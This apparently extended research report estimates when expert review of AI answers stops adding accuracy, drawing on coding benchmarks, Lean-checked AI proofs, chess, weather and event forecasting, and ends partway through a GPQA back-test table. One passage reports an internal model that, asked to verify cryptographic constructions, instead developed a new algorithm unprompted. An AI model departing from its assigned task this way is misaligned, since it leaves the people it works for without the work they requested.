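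The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase.

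Most of these tasks are scored automatically, which favours code that passes tests over code that a reviewer would accept. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents score substantially lower when graders assess their work as a whole. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that people still did better than models at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff also found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though newer models had become better at designing them over the year.

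### Dates for the three crossovers in coding

For self-contained programming tasks with checkable results, models had passed the answering crossover by November 2026 at the latest. There is no comparable date for work in a large private code base, where much of the difficulty is knowing what the system is supposed to do.

The judging crossover for finding functional bugs in open-source code probably came in the first half of 2026, if typical reviewers catch about half of the bugs that are eventually found. For paid contractors reading short pieces of code, it had come by mid-2024. Neither date accounts for false alarms, which a fair comparison would count for both models and people. Models have not clearly overtaken people at judging maintainability.

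The review crossover had probably not happened by July 2026, since reviewers would still have raised the best agent's detection rate by up to ten points. Code review also has a protection that the medical trials lacked, which should keep h low. A reviewer who objects to good code usually leaves a comment, and the author can reject it or rerun the tests after making the change.

Nobody has measured c and h for experienced programmers reviewing a current model's code. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to let AI review and approve some changes alone. The company could measure what a human reviewer adds by also sending a random subset of those changes to a person and counting the bugs found in each group over the following year.

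## Mathematics, where software can check the proof

Software can now check each step of a mathematical proof, and a proof covers every case, whereas tests check a program only on chosen inputs. Mathematics therefore has a way to verify answers without relying on the expert or the model, which medicine and law mostly lack. This also leaves human reviewers with less to check.

### How referees check a proof

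A journal sends a new proof to one or more specialists. A referee usually begins with the main claim and the outline of the argument, then works through the steps that look most likely to fail. She may try the argument on a small example, or ask whether the same reasoning would also prove something known to be false. Referees tend to trust steps that look routine, and few verify every line. Reviewing a long paper can take months, sometimes more than a year.

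Errors can survive expert review for a long time. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but could not check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a project that finished checking the whole proof with software in 2014.

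### How a proof checker works

Lean is a widely used proof checker. Suppose someone wants it to check that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. She writes the definitions in Lean's formal language. A whole number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k.
2. She writes the claim in the same language: for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.
3. She writes the proof. If m = j + j and n = k + k, then m + n = (j + k) + (j + k). An AI can write this part, and Lean has tools that fill in small steps.
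4. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, from earlier theorems or from the basic rules of logic. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

Only Lean's kernel needs to be trustworthy, because it checks every proof the same way, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The kernel is small enough that programmers have written independent versions to compare with it. A Lean file can contain placeholders for missing steps, but Lean flags them, and a proof is complete only if it has none.

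### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when formalizing this, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean would accept a one-line refutation of the misstated theorem.

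An error in the formal statement can be subtler than that. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from the late 2000s, concerns how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) compares the mathematics to a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most d switches adds its own amount to the reading, which always stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that, however many switches there are, flipping some single switch moves the reading, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d, where v measures how much the reading varies. A formal version that let this bound shrink as the number of switches grew would be an easy fact that experts have known for decades. The two versions can differ only in the order of a few symbols.

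Checking a statement is usually much quicker than checking a proof, but the reader has to trace every definition back to its source, and some statements depend on many definitions. A claim about how fast a program runs, for example, needs a formal definition of a computer and of what counts as one step.

Checking that formal statements match the original problems can lag behind the proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of them (about 156) came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

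If 3% of formal statements misstate the intended theorem, a reader who catches half of them would improve the set as long as she wrongly rejects fewer than about 1.5% of the faithful ones. That seems achievable, because she can support an objection by pointing to the definition that is wrong. Reading formal statements may therefore stay worthwhile longer than most kinds of review.

### From competition problems to open problems

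In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That was enough for a silver medal, but people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that this matched the world's best high-school students, but not yet research mathematicians.

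Models then moved from contests to open problems within about a year. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

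More proofs followed within days. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. With that exponent, the work needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows roughly as n^2.25.

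These results are hard to compare with experts' performance. OpenAI's model made progress on roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems it had tried. Mathematicians had solved none of them because the list included only problems they had not solved. The pace of solutions is a fairer measure. djbinder writes that dozens of open problems were solved within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. People produced some of these solutions with heavy AI assistance, so the pace does not measure models working alone.

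Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. Counterexamples are the easiest kind of result to check. A single one can disprove a general claim, and a reader can often verify it quickly.

Experts' expectations would have been a poor guide to some of the answers. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the matrix exponent was 2, though he doubted it. If they had judged the answer 9/4 without a proof, they would probably have rejected it, which would count as a reversal under h. A written proof protects against this, because a referee who rejects it has to name the step that fails, and someone can then check whether she is right. In mathematics, h should therefore be lower than it was for the doctors who rejected a model's correct diagnoses.

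### What experts added to two AI proofs

In the first case, experts rewrote and extended a model's work. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps. Researchers had long assumed that no method is much faster, and used that assumption as evidence that many other problems are hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the assumption with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. It also refutes the matching assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

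An Anthropic employee asked an internal Anthropic model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the underlying algorithm, in a session with no human input. The two experts had earlier tried a similar approach using different algebraic identities, without success.

Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one part of the argument with reductions that other researchers had already published. They also built a version that answers queries as they arrive, and used it to refute three more conjectures for some cases. The main conclusion was already right, so in terms of c and h they had nothing to correct. But their work still affects how valuable the result is. With a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, the new method saves less than 2% of the steps,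 so for now its value lies in the idea, which other researchers can use only if they understand it.

Anthropic had an internal model certify the main results in Lean after the paper was finished. The certificate covers the headline running times for whole numbers and every earlier result they depend on, but not the versions for real numbers or the three extra conjectures. Readers still have to rely on the two experts and ordinary refereeing for those.

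In the second case, experts read a proof that Lean had already accepted. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, ran its research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition for experts. According to InternetUA (2026), the physicist Phiala Shanahan also studied the formal version in Lean, a check that could reveal a formal statement that doesn't match the conjecture.

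Aaronson co-wrote the conjecture but had not yet understood the proof when he discussed it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it anyway because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through the proof and understood it. A claimed proof from 2019 had turned out to be wrong, so there was some reason for caution. The certificate alone would establish that the steps follow. The experts who read the proof add some assurance that the statement is the intended one, and they can explain why it is true.

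People can also misread a theorem that is correct and correctly stated. After the announcement, a computer science professor told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem limits quantum speed-ups only for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and it doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers. Aaronson, an expert, caught this mistake, which no proof checker could have done.

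### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

More than half of OpenAI's results had no complete certificate, so someone still has to judge proofs as ordinary text, and experts often disagree. *IMProofBench* (2025) compared mathematicians' scores for the same answers to its research-level problems, on a scale from 0 to 3. Two graders gave the same score 56.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. They came within one point of each other 89.6% of the time, compared with 62.5% for random scores. They agreed on whether the final result was correct in 93.7% of cases, but on whether the argument contained incorrect logic in only 66.7%. The usual graders might be more consistent because they know their own questions better.

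Expert graders seem to agree more on competition proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), their scores on a scale from 0 to 7 were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, compared with about 34% for random scores. Competition problems have known solutions and detailed marking schemes, which new research lacks.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) has the best figures for an AI grader. It compared an automatic grader with experts on 840 competition-style solutions by 14 models. Each model's average grade from the automatic grader correlated closely with its average from the experts, at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But averages can be right even when individual grades are wrong. A grader that gave half of each model's proofs two points too many and the other half two points too few would still rank the models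 perfectly. The paper recommends using the grader to supplement human checking.

Simple agreement rates can mislead. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tests AI judges on a set where experts passed only about 30% of the proofs. A judge that failed every proof without reading it would agree with the experts 71.5% of the time.

Like the grading studies in medicine and law, all of these comparisons use experts' marks as the answer key. *QEDBENCH* (2026) set a more careful human standard for university-level proofs. Its 48 experts worked for more than 1,000 hours, graded only problems in their own research areas, and marked in pairs where possible, with a third expert settling disagreements. That should remove many careless errors, but not mistakes that specialists in an area share.

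Lean makes a better test possible. Researchers could take proofs in ordinary language that also have a complete formal version, and change a step in half of them so that Lean can confirm the new step is false. Experts and models would then grade the same set of proofs. Without such a comparison, forecasters can't date the judging crossover in mathematics, even though the field has the best answer key for measuring it.

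### Correct proofs that few people understand

Even a perfect way to check answers would not settle mathematicians' dispute over AI. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' use of open problems as a benchmark. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest problems. The medallists accept that models can solve important problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, in a passage quoted in KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026).

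The medallists argue that a famous problem used to be a landmark because whoever solved it had usually found a new method. A company that produces solutions quickly might solve the problem without anyone learning the method. The medallists also complain of rushed announcements. OpenAI's release a few weeks later gave this complaint some support, since the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Liu's Chinese-language report on the declaration (2026) describes a further worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems. If fewer of them get that practice, fewer people will later be able to check a proof or a formal statement.

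One reply is that people no longer need to follow a proof to rely on it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. He therefore argues that building on formally verified machine proofs adds to mathematicians' tools. Nguyen works for one of the companies the declaration criticises, but his argument about correctness is sound if someone has checked the formal statement.

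In the second response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results. But universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing results, so Doğan thinks the medallists should also have called for changes to those rewards.

Understanding also has practical uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could do many new things with them, though he adds that people could also leave that work to AI. Experts can sometimes absorb a new proof quickly. For example, Roman Sauer reports in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used a technique he had used in his own papers.

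### The three crossovers in mathematics

Models had passed the answering crossover for well-defined open problems by October 2026. They passed it for school competitions in about July 2025, but that comparison was with students. Neither date covers choosing which questions to ask or developing a new theory, where success is much harder to score.

This report gives no date for when expert reviewers stop improving on AI models' judgments in mathematics, because there is no test of such judgments against an answer key that experts did not write. The date matters only for proofs without a formal version, since the software Lean checks the steps of formal proofs more reliably than any person or model.

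The point at which expert reviewers stop improving on AI models depends on whether software has checked the proof. Once the proof checker Lean has accepted a complete proof, an expert cannot make it more correct by re-checking the steps. She can still improve accuracy by checking that the formal statement matches the original problem, but no one has measured how often the two differ.

In October 2026, reviewers were still finding errors in proofs without a certificate. Within four days of OpenAI's release, the company had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. If those 17 were the only flawed results among the 372, about 95% were sound at first, and a referee who caught every flaw would do more harm than good only if they wrongly rejected more than about 5% of the sound ones. Few readers can have studied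 hundreds of papers in four days, so the true number of flaws is probably higher, and careful refereeing is probably still worthwhile. That would change if AI companies formalised every proof before releasing it.

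## How long people kept adding value in chess, weather and event forecasting

The answering crossover and the review crossover may have been about a year apart on written medical cases. Computers overtook people much earlier in chess and weather forecasting, so those fields have longer records of what people could still add. Event forecasting has a short record, but researchers published a projected crossover date that we can now compare with what happened.

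### Chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Strong players still occasionally beat the best programs after that, but the last to do so without computer help was in 2005, according to the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI, as summarised by Medical Economics. The answering crossover was in 1997 if it means winning a match against the best player, and in 2005 if it means no longer losing to any unaided player.

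In "freestyle" chess tournaments, teams could use any mix of people and programs. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. *The Rise and Fall*, an online account of these teams, quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful machine alone, and could also beat a strong player who used a machine badly. The most important skill was therefore probably knowing when to overrule a program, rather than playing well without one.

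The *JAMA* essay dates the end of this period to 2017, by which time programs alone had surpassed the best teams. That would make the period 12 years long counting from 2005, or 20 counting from 1997. The end date is much less certain than the other two, and Medical Economics cites no tournament or analysis of games to support it. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, had beaten a leading program, but that match involved no teams of people and programs. Two years later, Wilkenfeld wrote that chess computers had "left humans in the dust", but that compares computers with unaided people.

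Analysing the moves could help to settle when people stopped adding value in chess. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Ken Regan used strong programs to measure the errors in people's and computers' moves. Stockfish's evaluations of a position tended to be 50% to 60% higher than Rybka's, so Regan had to convert them to a common scale. A program used to judge moves also cannot give credit for a move better than its own choice, and a team would need such moves to improve on the program.

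Tournament results become less informative as programs get stronger, because more games end in draws. If 90% of games are drawn and a person's help raises a team's score from 50% to 51%, it would take about 1,000 games for that gain to exceed the usual margin of error. People may have stopped adding value years before 2017, or may have kept adding a little for some time afterwards.

### Rain and temperature

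Weather forecasters start from computer guidance and decide what to change, so their work is closer to review. In 2014, Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, compared forecasters at a US government centre with several kinds of guidance. For rain, they used the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

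A hit is a place where the forecast was for at least a given amount of rain and that much fell.

| Forecast | Forecasters against single models | Forecasters against the best automatic guidance, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 inch of rain, next day | 20–40% better than two US models since 1993; 5–15% better than the European model, 2008–12 | About equal |
| At least 3 inches, next day | Clearly better in 2012 | About equal |
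| At least 3 inches, three days ahead | No clear difference in 2012 | No clear difference |
| Highest temperature, 3–7 days ahead | About 4–9% better than corrected US guidance, 2007–12 | Worse for days 5–7 |

The forecasters' lead over the US models in predicting an inch of rain stayed roughly constant for two decades, although the models improved greatly. The threat score of one model, the Global Forecast System, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. An estimate for 2001 put the model 14 years behind the forecasters, so it would have caught up around 2015 if their score had stayed the same. But in 2012, at its long-term rate of progress, it still needed about 13 more years to reach the score they had by then. The forecasters stayed ahead because they used the models, so better guidance raised their own scores too.

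The forecasters' advantage on temperature shrank over 30 years, partly because the centre began comparing them with better guidance in 1998. Their advantage then grew again to about 5% after they gained a tool for weighting different models.

The best automatic guidance combined several forecasts and corrected their usual errors. For rain, this blend was ready an hour before the forecasters' own forecast and was at least as accurate, even for extreme rain. Much of the forecasters' earlier advantage may have come from combining models, which a program could also do.

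Forecasters seemed to know when a temperature forecast was badly wrong. When they changed the US guidance by at least 8°F, their forecasts were about 15% more accurate than the guidance, compared with about 5% for small changes. But they could also see the European model's better forecasts, so some of the large corrections may have come from that model.

Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth (2015), in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, compared official forecasts with corrected guidance from the European weather model at 79 US weather stations from 2012 to 2014. The guidance was more accurate than the official forecasts for overnight lows and the chance of rain, and nearly as accurate for daytime highs. It was not yet in routine use, so the comparison does not show whether forecasters would have improved on it.

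### Hurricanes and AI weather models

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the center's official track forecasts that year beat every model except Google DeepMind's. DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate for Atlantic storms up to three days ahead, and was also more accurate in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead.

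By 6 September 2026, DeepMind's lead in predicting hurricane tracks had grown to as much as 30% for five-day forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The forecasters could consult the model, so on average they would have predicted tracks more accurately by copying it. These figures are preliminary and cover only part of a season.

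Forecasters accept some of this loss of accuracy deliberately. They change a track gradually because officials planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. For Hurricane Lowell in 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error but jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

Results for wind strength differ between ordinary and extreme events. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks DeepMind first and the official forecast second at most lead times in 2025. But Cangialosi and colleagues found that forecasters were better than the guidance models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm suddenly strengthens. Forecasters did not have the same advantage in predicting the track of Hurricane Melissa, a Category 5 storm that hit Jamaica. NOAA,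 the center's parent agency, rated DeepMind's track forecast level with the official one or slightly better.

### ForecastBench and its projected date

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. Every two weeks the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, issues 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from data series, such as whether expected inflation will rise, and half from prediction markets and similar sites. The basic measure is the Brier score:

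Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty because people and newer models answered different questions.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the researchers extended that trend in a straight line.

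| Questions | Projected parity | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data series | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Markets | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | AI first ranked higher in June 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | Institute reported likely parity in July 2026 |

The overall projection put parity about four months too late, well within its interval. That success is less impressive because the systems that reached parity differed from the models behind the trend, which had simple prompts and no access to news. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the leading system in July, from Cassi AI, searched for current information and combined several models. The institute could not distinguish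 that system's accuracy from the superforecasters', but this does not show that the two were equal.

The human score is also old. It comes from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024 (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone, whereas they would normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

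Half of ForecastBench is also a kind of review test, because people and most of the systems see a market price before forecasting. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they were given. The superforecasters did better than the market, with a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100, but on only 57 questions. Most AI systems therefore reviewed market prices poorly, even as the best one caught up with the superforecasters.

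Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a more up-to-date human comparison. Ten professionals answer the same questions as the bots, can discuss them, and keep their forecasts hidden from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

so zero means equal and a negative score means the professionals did better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives average scores of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 for the four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, then −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference that chance could easily explain. A trend line through the first four scores would have shown the bots falling further behind, less than a year before they nearly caught up.

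By late 2026, the best AI systems had therefore roughly matched top forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, saying they equal or beat top human performance. He considers it an open question how well they handle conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. None of these tests let people revise an AI system's forecast, so they don't show when such revisions stop helping.

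### Why the gaps differ

| Case | Answering crossover | Review crossover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 to 2005 | About 2017, disputed | 12 to 20 years |
| Rain and temperature | Perhaps before 1993, untested | By 2012, for some forecasts | Perhaps 20 years or more |
| Hurricane tracks | Unknown | 2025 or 2026 | Unknown |
| World events | About mid-2026 | Unmeasured | Unknown |

The weather gap is a rough guess. Forecasters had computer guidance throughout the period, so nobody measured how they would have done without it. The guess assumes that unaided forecasters would already have been less accurate than the models when the rain comparison began in 1993.

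Weather forecasters stayed useful for a long time partly because they had newer information, such as radar and other observations that arrived after the model started its run. Their temperature forecasts were 7% to 9% more accurate than guidance issued eight hours earlier. But they were also 4% to 5% more accurate than guidance the same US system issued four hours after their forecast, so newer data was not their only advantage. In chess, people also seem to have helped programs for years, even though both see the same board.

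Forecasters also remained useful for rare events. Automatic corrections learn from past errors, and they have few examples of unusual weather. This may be why forecasters kept an advantage in predicting rapid intensification after losing it on ordinary hurricane tracks.

The faster a model improves, the shorter the gap between the two crossovers, even if the reviewer stays the same. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and her break-even point is 90%. To get from 80% to 90%, the model has to gain 0.81 in log-odds, which takes about ten years at 0.08 a year and about one year at 0.8. Rain models improved slowly over two decades, whereas forecasting bots made up most of their shortfall against professionals in under a year. A gap of 12 or 20 years is therefore probably too long for fields where models are now improving quickly.

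Fast feedback probably lengthened the gap in weather, because forecasters find out the next day whether changing the guidance was a mistake. After the European rain forecasts became available in the mid-2000s, forecasters nearly doubled their lead over those forecasts in about five years. Novak and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have learned when to depart from the model. They also credit forecasters for starting from the best guidance and changing it only when they are highly confident, which should keep h low.

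A lawyer may wait years to learn whether a correction was right, or never find out. This gives her less chance to learn when the model is wrong, so her review could stop helping sooner after the answering crossover than a weather forecaster's did. But she may know things about a client that the model doesn't, which could keep her review useful for longer. Without feedback, a firm could pass the review crossover and not notice.

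Chess, weather and event forecasting have usable records partly because outcomes arrive quickly and don't depend on expert opinion, so they are not a fair sample of expert work. In the LessWrong discussion *Gwern about centaurs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern predicts that no partnership between people and machines will stay useful for more than ten years. A commenter, norswap, replies that games with limited options and full information are a poor guide to other human activities. Gwern answers that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen generalised from the same games when human-machine teams were winning. Norswap's objection applies whether chess is used to predict that such partnerships will last or that they won't. For law or medicine, the gaps in these three fields give only a loose starting range, and even a rough trend from the field's own data should count for more.

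## Estimating the date when review stops helping

In chess, weather and event forecasting, the gap between the answering crossover and the review crossover varied too much to predict the gap in other fields. A field's own test scores give a better estimate. Review stops helping when the model's log-odds reach ln(c/h), so a forecaster needs to know how fast the log-odds are rising and how selective the reviewers are.

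### The procedure

1. Choose one test from the field and collect dated scores for each model that beat all earlier ones. Every score should come from the same questions, settings and grader.
2. Correct the scores for known faults in the answer key and convert them to log-odds.
3. Fit a straight line through the log-odds against the release dates. The slope, b, is the progress per month.
4. Have experts review a recent model's answers to the same kind of question, and calculate c, h and ln(c/h).
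5. Find when the line reaches that value. If the best model's accuracy is now a, then

months remaining = [ln(c/h) − ln(a/(1 − a))] / b

6. Repeat the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the slope, c, h and the answer key's error rate from the ranges that the data allow. The middle 95% of the resulting dates is the forecast range.

Step 1 requires identical settings because a change in set-up can look like months of progress. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and got an average of 55%, while the model's developer had reported 65%. At the rate models were then improving on that test, the difference equals about six months of progress. The effect can be larger for agents. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench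 Verified with a few simple tools. The best public set-up for the same model scored 62.2%.

### An invented case

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, so its log-odds of being right are 1.39, and they rise by 0.10 a month. Its reviewers correct 30% of its errors (c) and reverse 5% of its right answers (h), so ln(c/h) is ln 6, or 1.79. At that rate, the model's log-odds will close the 0.41 gap in about 4 months, when review should stop helping.

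If the model improves at half that speed, the crossover is 8 months away. If the reviewers correct only 20% of the errors, ln(c/h) is ln 4, which equals the model's log-odds today, so the crossover has already arrived. In this example, misestimating c by ten percentage points therefore matters as much as a large mistake about the speed of progress, and most organisations have never measured c.

The uncertainty is large even with decent data. Suppose these figures come from 500 answers, of which reviewers corrected 30 of the 100 wrong ones and reversed 20 of the 400 right ones, and the slope has a standard error of 0.02. The 95% range for the crossover date then runs from about two months ago to eleven months from now, and there is roughly an 8% chance that the crossover has already passed.

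That range assumes a perfect answer key. If 6% of the key is wrong and the model never repeats the key's mistakes, a measured accuracy of 80% means a true accuracy of 85%. With c and h unchanged, the crossover is about two weeks away. The simulation should include this possibility unless someone has checked the key.

The range around an estimated date usually extends further after the estimate than before it, because the calculation divides by the slope, and a slope near zero gives a very late date. Pimpale and colleagues estimated that models would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

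### Choosing a curve

A straight line in log-odds is already an S-curve in accuracy, which climbs slowly from near zero, then faster, then slowly again as it nears 100%. This shape is a reasonable default when models can't score well by guessing and the answer key is sound. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared an S-curve with a more flexible curve for GPQA Diamond scores plotted against the computing power used in training, and the two were largely similar.

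Many tests have a different floor or ceiling. Guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test, and faults in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. A more general curve is

score = g + (u − g) / (1 + e^−(α + βt))

where g is the score from guessing, u is the ceiling, t is time, and α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. Before comparing this curve with ln(c/h), a forecaster has to convert it back into the share of answers that are actually right.

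The S-curve's ceiling should come from an audit of the answer key, because the early part of the curve looks almost the same whatever its ceiling. As METR warns, small differences in early data can therefore produce very different estimates of where growth will stop.

When a test is nearly saturated, or has only a few dated scores, it helps to pool many tests. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, does this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

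ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. A hard test can then take over from an easy one on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks in this way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the resulting scale is harder to interpret than METR's, which expresses ability in human working time.

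Forecasts of model scores seem to improve when they are based on a pooled measure of ability. Pimpale and colleagues tested several methods on 38 models by fitting earlier scores and predicting later ones. When they predicted the best models' scores directly from release dates, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points. When they predicted a pooled measure of ability first, and then the score from that measure, the error fell to 8.2 points. Some test periods were only two months long, so this is weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

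To estimate a crossover date, a forecaster needs both an index and a second curve that relates the index to accuracy in a particular field, such as cardiology or tax law. Adding parameters is risky with so little data. For example, METR (2026) found that its time-horizon fits predicted unseen tasks better when all models shared the same steepness than when each model's steepness was estimated separately.

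### From 47.7% to 71.9% in five months

On the code-review benchmark, the best agent caught 47.7% of the known bugs in February 2026 and 71.9% in July. In log-odds, that is a rise from −0.09 to 0.94, or about 0.21 a month. At that rate, reaching 90% (2.20) would take another six months, until about January 2027.

This calculation can't support a forecast of when review will stop helping. It uses only two data points, and a line fits any two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether progress was steady. Sampling error alone gives a range of about five to eight months for the wait, but that range doesn't account for progress speeding up or slowing down.

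The 90% target is also arbitrary. A detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so h has no meaning here and 90% is not a break-even point. If only the first finding in each review counts, detection rose so slowly (from about 36% to 42%) that reaching 90% would take more than four years.

The date also depends on the model's settings. Yang and colleagues found that increasing a model's reasoning effort could raise its detection rate from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. At the February-to-July rate of improvement, a gain that large would take about four months. A company that runs its reviewer on a cheap setting could reach any given detection rate months after the benchmark's best agent does.

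### A back-test on GPQA

GPQA Diamond has enough history to test the method on an answering crossover. Epoch AI has run the test on models released since mid-2023. By the end of June 2024, six releases in its table had set a new best score:

| Release | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
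| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% |

A straight line fitted to the log-odds of these six scores rises by 0.069 a month. A second fit adjusts for the 25% score expected from guessing. The table compares both fits' predictions with the first release to pass each expert baseline in the same evaluator's tests.

| Expert baseline | Plain line | Line with a 25% floor | What happened |
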